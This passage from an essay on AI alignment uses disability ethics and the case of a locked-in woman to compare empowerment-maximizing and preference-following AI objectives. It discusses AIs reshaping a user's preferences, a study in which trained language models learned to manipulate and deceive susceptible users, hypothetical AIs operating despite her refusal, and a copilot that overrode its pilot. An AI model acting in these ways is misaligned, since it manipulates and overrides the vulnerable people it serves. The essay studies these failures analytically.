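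Nussbaum's test case was Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Nussbaum described her as a captivating and affectionate woman in her twenties who loved music and pretty dresses and responded with joy to affection. Sesha had cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, could not walk or talk, and depended on others for all her daily care. Nussbaum accepted that even excellent care would leave her below the threshold for some capabilities. She wrote in *Frontiers of Justice* that if a treatment could bring Sesha up to the threshold, society should provide the treatment and pay for it. She added that a decent society would also prevent such severe impairments in the womb if it could.

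Nussbaum starts from what society owes Sesha, but she ends up supporting both repair and prevention, because she thinks it is good for a human being to have the capabilities on her list. An empowerment-maximizing AI would also favor treatment, without needing the list. But Nussbaum would say society still owed Sesha a full share of concern if no treatment existed, whereas an AI maximizing total empowerment would value her only for her few bits of empowerment, and would stop trying to help her if nothing could raise them.

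Silvers and Stein cite Kittay as a leading advocate of a public ethic of care, which makes needing and giving care central to justice. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005), she argued that a person's moral standing depends on relationships rather than on capacities such as reasoning, and that being somebody's child is among the most important relationships. An AI designed on this principle would keep Sesha on the list whatever she could do. It would also have a reason to protect her time with her parents, even if that time didn't expand her options. The principle deals with the problem of exclusion, but designers would still need a rule for how much of a shared budget Sesha should get.

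An implant that let the locked-in woman write would leave her mind as it was, but a treatment that gave Sesha language and abstract thought would alter her mind so much that her parents might wonder whether they still had the same daughter. Cannell acknowledged that a practical version of empowerment would have to recognize the same agent over time, and he thought a realistic model of the self would do this. The empowerment score would rise whether the treatment improved Sesha or replaced her with someone more capable, so the AI would need a separate way to tell which had happened.

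### Whether fewer options make a life worse

In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is a *mere difference*, comparable to sex or sexual orientation, and not a *bad difference* that by itself makes people worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her claim does not cover cognitive disabilities such as Sesha's. It is mainly about what disability does in itself, and allows that a disability can be bad for someone in particular surroundings. Barnes also accepts that some specific disabilities may be exceptions.

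The encyclopedia questions how much disagreement this leaves. Hardly anything is good or bad in every setting, so someone who denies that disability is bad in itself may be denying very little. Few philosophers, if any, hold the much stronger view that disability would typically have no net effect on well-being in a world without discrimination. Barnes can therefore agree that the locked-in woman would be better off with a device that let her write, but she rejects the inference from "this person is paralysed" to "this person's life is worse". An empowerment-maximizing AI makes a very similar inference whenever it values the woman's life by her score.

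Many philosophers would defend a version of that step. They argue that disability usually leaves people with fewer options and that having fewer options is bad for a person, so disability is probably bad for a person. For an empowerment-maximizing AI, the second premise is not open to argument, because the AI's objective defines options as what is good.

Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman challenge that premise. They argue that people can reach the important goods of life, such as pleasure, knowledge, achievement and friendship, by many routes, and that most people have more routes than they need. For example, someone who cannot see a sunset can still hear a symphony. If an AI listed only those four goods, the woman would have 2 bits, the same as everyone else, as long as she could reach each of them. If it listed every activity through which people reach them, she would have lost most of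 her score, even if she could still reach all four goods.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that each disability must be somewhat bad by itself. A person who had every disability at once would surely be worse off than most people, he reasoned, and discrimination would not be the whole reason. He thought the simplest explanation was that the bad effects of the separate disabilities add up. Asch and Wasserman argue instead that a person who loses one route to a good can use another, and is worse off when few or no routes are left.

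If they are right, this could happen in locked-in syndrome, because it removes speech, walking and hand use at the same time. The woman may still have friendship, knowledge and pleasure, but she reaches nearly all of them through the same eye movements and the same helper. A dead battery or a missed shift could cut her off from nearly all of them at once. Wasserman and Asch call this a matter of *welfare security*. They say that even people with major disabilities who live as well as others may need more effort or luck to do so, and are at greater risk of losing what they have.

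This gives an AI a reason to help her that doesn't treat her life as defective, and empowerment can partly capture it. Suppose she has two goals and can reach either one whenever her eye tracker works, which is nine days in ten. Her goal-attainment power is 0.70 bits. An equally reliable spare that fails independently would raise it to 0.97 bits. An AI that counted only the outcomes she could reach with the equipment working would assign the spare no value.

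Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu disagree with Barnes, but their theory doesn't support the AI's inference either. On their *welfarist account*, a disability is a lasting feature of a person that reduces her well-being in her circumstances, leaving aside the effects of prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this departs from ordinary usage, because people do not usually think of "harmless disability" as a contradiction. On the welfarist account, a low capacity is not automatically a disability. The woman's paralysis would count as one only if it made her life go worse, and an able-bodied person's severe shyness might count for the same reason.

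An AI using this definition would have to find out how well her life was going before deciding whether she had anything to repair. Barnes, Kahane and Savulescu disagree about how often disability does harm, but none of them would let an AI measure what a person can do and infer from that alone whether her disability harms her.

Kahane and Savulescu also argue that if disability were neutral, making someone disabled would be about as acceptable as curing them, but most people think it is much worse. Barnes answers that there are other reasons not to disable people. It interferes with their lives without their consent, they may dislike the result, and adapting to a disability is hard even if living with one is not. Kahane and Savulescu reply that disabling someone still seems wrong when none of these reasons applies. Barnes suspects that it seems wrong then only to people who already believe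 disability is bad.

All three of Barnes's reasons also apply to cures. A surgeon who operated on the woman against her will would be interfering with her life, she might dislike the result, and after years of paralysis she would have to adapt again. The formula counts a drop from 10 bits to 1 as a loss of 9 bits and a rise from 1 to 10 as a gain of 9. A difficult adjustment could temporarily reduce that gain. But the formula gives no weight to interference itself, which many people consider the main reason to leave her alone.

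### Changing the body or changing the surroundings

According to the *social model* of disability, much of what disabled people cannot do is caused by how others have arranged the world. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Injustice Anywhere* says that people with physical impairments can be "enabled or disabled by the world around them". An AI guided by this model would start by changing stairs, software and staffing, and would not treat a person's body as the problem.

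*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes empowerment as reflecting an agent's sensors and means of action as the environment connects them. A person's score therefore depends on their surroundings as well as their body, and it can be high in one building and low in the next. An AI that maximizes empowerment will notice a missing ramp that a doctor who looks only at the patient's legs may miss.

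But the AI cannot tell from a low score whether the cause is the person's body or the buildings around them. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair lives in a town with 16 public buildings, and 14 of them have steps at the door. He can choose between two buildings, which gives him 1 bit of empowerment. He would have 4 bits if the town built 14 ramps, if an operation let him climb steps, or if both happened. Either change alone recovers the full 3 bits, so the AI cannot use the score to divide the loss between his body and the town.

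The AI's choice would depend on the price. If each ramp costs 1 unit of money and the operation costs 10, the AI would operate, because opening all 16 buildings to him with ramps would cost 14. If a second wheelchair user moves to the town, two operations would cost 20 units and the ramps would still cost 14, so the AI would build the ramps, even though the first man's body, his wishes and what the town owes him have not changed.

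Other details of the measure would also affect the decision. An operation helps him wherever he goes, so the AI has more reason to change his body if it counts what he can do in many places over a long time. Ramps serve everyone who cannot climb steps, including people who become disabled later, so an AI that looks after a whole town has more reason to build them than one that serves a single user. Silvers and Stein observe that most accommodations are necessary only because of how society has chosen to build things, and that most seem to cost very little. If so, an AI with accurate prices would often change the surroundings, but only as long as that remained better value.

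Many disabled people would object to the AI treating a ramp and an operation as interchangeable, because the operation puts the man at risk and implies that he is what needs fixing, while the ramp demands nothing of him. Ashley Shew, who writes about technology and disability, uses the word *technoableism* for the belief that technology should eliminate disability, and says that this belief often appears under the guise of empowerment. She means empowerment in the ordinary sense, not channel capacity, but her warning applies to both.

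Designers could try to build the distinction in by having the AI first estimate how a person would fare without unjust barriers, then treat only the remaining loss as a possible reason to change her body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this estimate is hard to make because people disagree about what a world without discrimination against disabled people would contain, the same person might do better in some such worlds than in others, and nobody can observe any of them. It suggests a more manageable standard: how people would fare if society met only the minimum that justice requires. An AI could remove barriers that violate that minimum before it proposed any surgery, but people would have to set the minimum, since it cannot be derived from channel capacity.

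How much new surroundings can help the locked-in woman depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the list covers only the states of her room, equipment that responds to her eyes can close nearly all of the gap in capacity between her and other people. If it includes every message a person could send, nearly all of the gap would remain even with the best such equipment, and the AI would attribute it to her body.

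## What an AI that follows preferences would do instead

An AI with a *preference-respecting objective* tries to do what a person wants, including leaving them alone if they wish. It would need to know whether the locked-in woman wanted the implant, and she has already refused it by looking down. It would not need to work out whether her body or her surroundings caused her low score. This approach handles her refusal far better than empowerment does, but it has serious problems, and some of them are worst for people who depend on the AI for every conversation.

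### Learning what a person wants

The usual model of an AI that follows preferences is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. A reward function gives a value to everything that could happen, and part of it, written $\theta$, represents what the person cares about. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a *prior*, a probability for each value that $\theta$ might have. At each step both of them act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's $\theta$. The robot therefore has no separate aim, and it has a reason to learn what the person cares about. For example, if it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

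The reward depends on what happens, no matter who causes it. If the woman wants to be free of pain, the reward rises when a nurse relieves it without being asked, even though the woman gains no new option.

Because the person also gains when the robot understands her, she may act differently than she would alone. In one example, a person can make two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and a robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Alone, she would make two staples, but the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A locked-in person has good reason to teach the robot in this way. She might use her first few signals to give a standing instruction, such as never to arrange surgery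 without asking her, and let the nurse choose tonight's dinner.

Finding the best strategy for such a game is hard, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues greatly simplify the problem by proving that the robot need only track the present state of the world and its beliefs about $\theta$ to act optimally. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier tests used small grid worlds with about ten possible rewards. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly, and fast enough for live use, when one step settles what the person wants. An answer about surgery might be such a step, but only if the robot can read it clearly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which the two partners learn over many rounds. These methods approach at least 63 per cent of the reward of the best joint strategy, and the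 paper proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

### What a few answers can settle

The woman's question is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the AI reads 70 per cent of her signals correctly and starts with even odds on whether she wants the implant. Each "no" it reads is 7/3 times as likely if she is refusing as if she is accepting, so it multiplies the odds of a refusal by 7/3, and each "yes" divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters. If the AI has read $d$ more noes than yeses, then

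$$P(\text{she refuses}) = \frac{1}{1+(3/7)^{d}}$$

The AI can be 93 per cent confident of her decision after three matching answers, and 99 per cent confident after six. It will misread some signals, so getting six more answers one way than the other takes about 15 questions on average, or 75 seconds. In that time her channel capacity is less than 2 bits, while an ordinary person's is about 750. An empowerment-maximizing AI would therefore rate her as nearly powerless, even though an AI that follows preferences would have learned what she had decided.

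Her weak communication channel still matters when her wish is detailed. She would need at least seven minutes to pick one of 1,024 options through signals this noisy, compared with 50 seconds if the AI read her signals perfectly. An AI that spent the same few minutes with everyone would learn much less about her than about people who can talk, and would guess the rest from what people usually want.

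An assistance game doesn't give her a veto either. The AI maximizes the reward it expects, so it weighs the chance that it has misread her against what is at stake. If it were 93 per cent sure that she didn't want the implant, it would still operate if the benefit to her if she did want it were more than about 13 times the harm if she didn't. After six answers it would be 99.4 per cent sure, and the benefit would have to be more than about 161 times the harm. But another answer takes only five seconds and the surgery can wait, so the AI would normally ask again before taking that risk. It could also ask what risk she would accept, and seven clear answers would be enough to determine her lowest acceptable chance of survival to within one percentage point.

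Her answer made almost no difference to an empowerment-maximizing AI. With an AI that follows preferences, a clear enough refusal can stop an operation that she would be 99 per cent likely to survive, because she has already weighed the risk in her own way.

Much depends on the prior, however. Suppose the designers assume that 95 per cent of people in her position would want the implant. After three matching noes, the AI would still put the probability of a refusal at only 40 per cent. Six noes would raise it to 89 per cent, and nine to 99. The extra answers would take only seconds, and enough evidence eventually outweighs any prior that gives refusal some probability. If the prior gave refusal a probability of zero, the AI would never change its estimate, however often she looked down.

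Repeating a question also helps only if the errors are independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has set up the camera with up and down reversed, six matching "no" answers give 94 per cent confidence, and even a thousand can't raise it above 95 per cent. The AI can easily check for this kind of error by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, such as whether her name is Anna.

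### When no answer comes

If a person is completely locked in, she has no movement for the AI to read. A signal that is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1, so it doesn't change the AI's belief about what she wants. The AI then has to rely on what she said earlier and what other people report about her.

Suppose a woman with ALS refuses an implant while she can still answer, and the AI is 99 per cent sure that it understood her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that $\theta$ never changes, so her refusal would hold for good. But if there is a 5 per cent chance each year that she changes her mind, in either direction, the AI's confidence should fall to 79 per cent after five years and 67 per cent after ten. At ten years, it would operate if the possible benefit were a little more than twice the possible harm.

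Her sister may know her well, but the AI can't assume that everything the sister says about her is accurate. If the sister is right about such things seven times in ten, her answer is still only 70 per cent likely to be right after the AI has asked her six times, because she will repeat any mistake. Three relatives who agree would raise the figure to 93 per cent only if they had formed their opinions separately, which families rarely do.

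A preference-respecting AI also has its own reason to favour an implant for someone who is silent. One reliable yes or no would improve every later decision about her, so the device would be valuable for that information even before she used it to get anything she wanted. The AI could easily overrate this benefit, because attempts to restore communication in completely locked-in patients have had mixed and disputed results. But it would not favour the implant regardless of how small the chance of success was, as an empowerment-maximizing AI does when a person scores 0. It would also have to weigh her pain, the risk of losing years she might be enjoying, and the fairly good evidence that she once said no.

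### Whether to discount her contentment

A person's wishes may result from what she has lost. The standard illustration is the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Jon Elster uses the fable to challenge the idea of judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, even though he thinks them sour only because he can't have them. Elster called wants formed in this way *adaptive preferences*, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists them among the reasons why an AI should not simply follow the preferences that people's behaviour reveals.

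*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) repeats Amartya Sen's example from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Widows suffered more malnutrition than widowers, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. An AI that sent doctors to whoever was least satisfied would therefore have sent them to the widowers.

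Not every preference that adjusts to circumstances is suspect. On accounts in Elster's tradition, it depends on how the preference formed. The fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour fooled himself, but if he had knowingly cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit, nobody would need to correct him. Martha Nussbaum thought this drew the line in the wrong place, because most adults have given up a childhood dream, such as becoming a great opera singer, without ever deciding to, and are none the worse for it. She looked instead at what people had come to prefer. In settling what everyone is owed, she gave no weight to a habitual preference for going without one of her central capabilities.

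According to Begon, Elizabeth Barnes argued in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) that Nussbaum's test would dismiss the views of disabled people who value their lives, because it treats a disabled life as the wrong thing to prefer, which is the claim in dispute. Barnes also argued that the same reasoning could explain away the contentment of gay people or women as mere adjustment to an unfortunate condition. She proposed distrusting preferences that result from mistreatment, such as a kidnap victim's attachment to the kidnapper, and trusting those that come from a feature of the person herself. She considered disability such a feature.

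In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) shares Barnes's distrust of the sceptics but thinks this reply proves less than it seems to. A sceptic who believes that disability makes life worse but being gay does not can apply the argument to one and not the other. Barnes also argues that past mistakes about minorities should make people more willing to believe them now. Marsh answers that this argument can also go too far, because it would support hermits who insist that not wanting human company is merely another way to live, which many people doubt.

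He also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Someone who says she values her life as it is has excellent evidence, but if she says she would have been no happier without her disability, she is comparing her life with one she may never have led. The locked-in woman is better placed than many people to make that comparison, since she lived for decades before her stroke. But she has never lived with the implant, so her refusal depends partly on a prediction. The AI would do well to offer her accounts from people who have one and leave the decision to her.

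Marsh himself favours trusting what disabled people say about their own lives. He argues that if ordinary psychology leads them to make peace with a bad situation, it does the same for everyone else, so a sceptic should discount able-bodied people's good opinion of their own lives equally. He adds that disbelieving someone about her own life can hurt and insult her, which is a reason for caution when nobody can be certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* reports that people often distrust disabled people's testimony without good reason.

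If designers made an AI discount her refusal even modestly, to protect her from false contentment, the AI could never fully accept it. Suppose the AI reads her signals perfectly and starts with even odds on whether the implant would be good for her. It also assumes that, if the implant would be good for her, there is a 30 per cent chance that adaptation would make her refuse it anyway. After she says no, the AI would be only 77 per cent confident that she is better off without the operation. Asking again would not raise that confidence, because the supposed adaptation would produce the same answer each time. The AI would operate if the possible benefit were more than 3.3 times the possible harm.

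Begon handles the widows better by distinguishing a person's interests from what she is entitled to, since a preference can be a poor guide to one and not the other. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be acting rationally, but her satisfaction gives the state no reason to send her less food. Begon would set aside some preferences when deciding what people are owed, especially those of people who never had the opportunity they reject. She names severe paralysis as a condition that removes central capabilities whatever society does. But she expects few theorists to use adaptation to justify forcing anyone to live in a particular way.

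For the woman, this means that she should be offered an implant even if she is content, but that the offer gives nobody a right to operate on her. This seems right, and nobody has to decide whether she has fooled herself.

### When the AI can change what she wants

Somebody can also deliberately lead a person to want less. Suppose the woman wants an eye tracker that costs 10 units of money. An AI that scores itself on satisfied wishes could buy the tracker, or it could keep mentioning how often trackers break until she stopped wanting one. Either way she ends up with no unmet wish, and the second method is cheaper.

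In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem mathematically by letting the AI's actions change $\theta$, which earlier work assumed was fixed. Two of them, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, had also worked on the original assistance games. In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first step at −100, but afterwards he values each further dose at +100. His total satisfaction, counted as he feels it, is positive from the third step on, so an AI that maximizes this total converts him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple settings where the AI can change a person's wishes only once, and permanently. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the present one could ever be, an AI that maximizes satisfaction as it happens will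 make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Planning over a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from gradually changing a person's preferences, but it will serve clickbait even if that makes the person trust it less later.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that an AI could have when people's wishes change. The refused implant shows how much they differ. Suppose the operation is certain to work, and the woman now rates each year with the implant 1 point worse than a year without it. After living with it for a year, she would rate each year with it 1 point better. The AI looks 20 years ahead, and leaving her alone counts as 0.

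| What the AI maximizes | Value of operating | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction each year, by her wishes in that year | 18 | Operates |
| Satisfaction over all years, by her final wishes | 20 | Operates |
| Satisfaction over all years, by her present wishes | −20 | Leaves her alone |
| Satisfaction by the wishes she would have had without the AI | −20 | Leaves her alone |
| Satisfaction each year, provided the AI does not affect her wishes | Ruled out | Leaves her alone |
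| Satisfaction in the coming year only | −1 | Leaves her alone |
| Satisfaction by one set of wishes that the designers pick | −20 or 20 | Depends on the set |
| Only improvements that she would prefer under any wishes she might come to have | −20 by her present wishes | Leaves her alone |

Most of the eight objectives respect her refusal, but several do so by holding her to it even if she later changes her mind. Suppose that she refused all further treatment a month after her stroke, and two years later she decides, without prompting, that she wants the implant. An AI that judges everything by her first wishes would turn her down, and would have a reason to talk her back into refusing. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The last objective in the table also fails her, because it still counts her old wishes against the operation.

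Following a person's original wishes can also make them miserable. In another of their examples, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an AI that follows his original ambition keeps him at it. Such an AI could likewise keep encouraging a woman to use an implant she had desperately wanted but came to loathe.

If the AI judges by the wishes the locked-in woman would have had without it, it deals well with both her refusal and her later change of mind. But this approach ignores improvements that a good teacher or therapist might bring about, and it too can trap Derek. It also has a problem in the woman's own case. If the AI is the only thing that reads her eyes, then without it she would have talked to nobody, and the wishes she would have formed in that silence are a strange standard to hold her to.

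Carroll and colleagues found that none of the eight objectives avoids both bad influence and excessive caution, and they doubt that a simple solution exists. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

Later work has found the incentive in trained systems. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behave properly with the rest, which would make the problem hard to notice from average results. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often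 it happens to real people. A person who can't easily check what the AI tells her with a friend seems more likely than most to be open to manipulation.

The size of the effect on real people is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Some studies it cites found that tailoring messages to the individual added about 3 points, while others found little or no effect. These figures may not predict the effect of depending on a single system for years. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a gradual effect it calls "preference laundering", in which the user comes to want what the system aims for, so the system seems to be serving her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that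 satisfied preferences alone can't show whether a system respected people or reshaped them.

An empowerment-maximizing AI has less reason to make her want less, but it has a reason to make her want more, as Steven Byrnes's brainwashing example suggests. Neither objective protects her mind by itself, so designers would need a separate limit on how the AI may influence her.

### Several people and one budget

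An AI that knows what everyone wants must still decide whose preferences to satisfy when they conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of several people with competing aims to later work, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) addresses it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the common assumption that the AI should maximize some combination of everyone's preferences, partly because of the long-standing difficulties in combining them.

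Suppose again that 10 units of money could buy the woman an eye tracker or buy a small improvement for each of ten able-bodied people. If the AI counts satisfied wishes, it will help the ten, because that satisfies ten wishes instead of one. It could count how strongly people want things instead, but there is no natural scale for comparing the strength of different people's wishes. One common method is to score each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. If the eye tracker would raise her score by 0.5, and the alternative would raise each of the others' scores by 0.01, the AI would buy the eye tracker, because the others' gains add up to only 0.1.

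But if she has come to accept doing without, the tracker might take her only a twentieth of the way, and she would lose by 0.05 to 0.1 because she had coped well. Empowerment avoids this, since contentment doesn't raise her score. Begon's distinction explains why it should, because her wishes are a good guide to what should happen to her but a poor guide to how large a share she is owed.

### Combining wishes with empowerment

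The simplest mixture is an AI that maximizes empowerment but must not do anything a person has refused. If the woman looks down to refuse something, the AI searches for another way to give her options, such as a better camera.

The wording of the rule matters a great deal when signals are unreliable. If the AI may operate unless it is 99 per cent sure that she refuses, three noes are not enough to stop it, and a person who is completely locked in has no protection. If it may operate only when it is 99 per cent sure that she consents, she is protected when she gives no signal, but she also can't get an implant she might long for unless someone else decides for her. The second rule is safer for an AI whose main aim always favours the operation.

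The AI would still have a motive to keep asking until it misread a yes, and how well this would work depends on how it counts her answers. Suppose it reads 70 per cent of her signals correctly and stops when either answer leads by six. If she meant no, it would wrongly record her consent about 0.6 per cent of the time. If it started afresh every month for 20 years, the chance of at least one false consent would be 77 per cent, even if she refused every time. If it kept a running count of all her answers, the chance that yes would ever lead by six would stay at about 0.6 per cent, however long it kept asking. She could still change her mind, but she would need several minutes of answers to outweigh the old ones. A veto also would not stop the AI from wearing her down until she really did say yes.

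Designers could also reverse the mixture and let the AI follow her wishes as long as her power does not fall. The AI would then accept her refusal of the implant, but it could not talk her out of using an eye tracker and then take it away. It also could not help her give the tracker to somebody else, even if she had good reasons to.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a more thorough blend. Their robot does not try to learn what people actually want, partly because they think goals change and that behaviour may not be enough to identify them. At the end of the 2026 paper, however, they propose exploring a middle ground with assistance games. The robot would start out ignorant of people's goals, learn about them, and weight each possible goal by the probability that the person has it:

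$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g P(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability the robot currently assigns to the person having goal $g$, and $C_g$ is, as before, her discounted chance of achieving it. Designers could move the robot anywhere between a pure empowerer and a pure assistant by changing how fast it learns and forgets.

The refused implant shows how the weights given to different goals change the robot's decision. Suppose the operation is certain to work, and the robot considers 257 goals. One is to avoid surgery, and the other 256 are the outcomes the implant would let her choose among, two of which she can already reach. With equal weights, the robot operates, because operating secures 256 goals and leaving her alone secures only 3. It leaves her alone once the probability it gives to the goal of avoiding surgery rises to just under 50 per cent, with the rest spread evenly. At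 70 per cent accuracy, she can raise it that far with seven matching noes, which take her 35 seconds.

Forgetting can undo this. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure of her refusal, and its beliefs then move 5 per cent of the way back towards equal weights each month, it will favour the operation again after 13 months. Some forgetting is sensible, because people change their minds. But the robot would have to ask her again before the 13 months were up, rather than simply act afterwards.

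The weights also change how her score compares with other people's. If the robot is certain that all she wants is to avoid surgery, and she avoids it, her score is 0, which is now the highest anyone can have because the weights add up to 1. The inequality-averse rule would then treat her as needing no help, and she would lose the priority her paralysis had given her. An AI could avoid this by using the unweighted score to set her share of the budget and her wishes to decide what happens to her body, so that the money for the implant would still be available if she changed her mind next year.

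## Experiments with assistants trained to empower

Most assistants trained to empower people have worked with simulated people in grid worlds, where everyone moves around a board one square at a time. The earliest of these experiments started with a person who, rather like the locked-in woman, could not move until someone else acted.

### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues trapped a simulated person on a grid, behind blocks too heavy for the person to push. In some trials two blocks closed off a corner, and in others four blocks surrounded the person in the centre. The assistant could slide any block onto a free neighbouring square, but it wasn't told which square the person was trying to reach. One version of the assistant estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different states they ended in. Other versions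 tried to infer the person's goal from how the person moved.

The table gives the results over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in the trials that succeeded.

| Assistant | Reached the goal from the corner | Steps | Reached the goal from the centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
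| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant slid a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then stood next to the block and waited. Because the assistant learned only from movement, it got no more evidence and left the block where it was. A locked-in person would give such an assistant even less evidence. But the comparison makes goal inference look worse than it would in a real case, because this assistant couldn't ask questions. The locked-in woman could tell it which square she wanted in less than a minute, if it read her signals correctly.

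The empowering assistant's perfect record depends on the person having been trapped by blocks, not by an inability to walk. The assistant's calculations assumed that she could step onto any free adjacent square. If she couldn't walk, moving the blocks would not add to the places she could reach, so the assistant's objective would not reward moving them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeats the test on harder grids, with 5, 7 and 10 blocks. The 2020 method did worse on these than an assistant that acted at random. A newer method, which learns to estimate effective empowerment from experience, did much better. An assistant with a sensible goal can therefore fail to help, or even do harm, if it estimates that goal badly. This would matter for a patient, whose surroundings are more complicated than these grids.

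In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their own measure, goal-attainment power, in a similar way. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and had no information about the real one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the way. The robot found these steps itself, because each one brought the person closer to having more places to go.

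Five runs on one small grid can show that a robot can learn this behaviour from the measure, but not much else. There was only one person, so the experiment could not test the part of the formula that gives priority to people with less power than others. The door was also the only obstacle. The robot could not change the person's body, and the person could not refuse the robot's help, so the experiment could not test what happens when someone turns down an implant. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham write that tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings are "crucially needed".

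### Sharing the controls

Du and colleagues also ran an experiment with real people playing the computer game Lunar Lander. The player fires three thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags, which most people find very hard. A software copilot could change the player's commands. It wasn't given the flags' location, so it had to work from the player's last 20 commands.

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 each played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot, which was trained to land successfully. They played another 50 with a copilot that also received a small bonus for keeping the craft easy to steer. They landed 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the other.

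Calculating empowerment itself would have taken too long during a game, so the bonus used a substitute. At each moment, the copilot simulated ten random futures and measured how widely the craft's final positions were spread. This measures how steerable the craft is, regardless of who is steering, so the bonus would be just as large if the pilot were completely locked in and unable to move.

Before the study, Du and colleagues tested the copilots with simulated pilots, each flawed in some way. These pilots are crude, but they are the closest thing in the experiment to disabled users.

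| Simulated pilot | Lands alone | With the ordinary copilot | With the steerability bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no commands | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Can only steer left and right | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The pilot who gives wrong commands resembles a locked-in person whose helper misreads three signals in ten. The ordinary copilot made this pilot slightly worse, while the copilot with the bonus nearly tripled the pilot's landings. A steady craft gives the pilot time to correct a mistake, and a person whose signals often go wrong would also benefit from that time. The slow pilot got no benefit from the bonus. When the pilot gave no commands, the copilot made every landing by itself, so those landings are evidence of good care but not of empowerment.

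The human players agreed that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the game easier. They also rated their own control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players commented that the copilot kept the craft more stable and left them less control over the side thrusters, but most could adapt to this.

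When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, whereas a craft that has landed has no options left. Of all the experiments, this one is closest to the refused implant, because the pilot wanted something that would reduce the options and the copilot prevented it. Du and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and it happened in a game, where nobody was harmed. But the copilot did what the formula predicts, and only a much larger reward for landing had otherwise kept it from doing so.

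Myers and colleagues tested their newer method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. One cook was a program trained to imitate human players, and the other was the assistant. In the three kitchens they tried, the pair scored 72, 8.4 and 91 points with the empowering assistant, and 59, 6.0 and 69 with one that acted at random. With an assistant that tried to infer the other cook's aims, the pair scored 60, 6.0 and 39.

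In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. It ignored a second pot that was nearly full, because following the cook's lead increased the effect of what the cook had just done. This approach suits a kitchen where both cooks can move, but it might greatly delay the meal if one of them could act only rarely. An assistant that works by amplifying a person's actions has little to amplify when that person signals very slowly, and it may leave undone whatever she hasn't started.

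The method also assumes that the assistant can observe everything the person does, which would be hard to guarantee for someone whose actions are small eye movements. Myers and colleagues also warn about whom designers choose to empower, noting that changing a single sign in the method could train an assistant to take power away from somebody.

### When she is not the user

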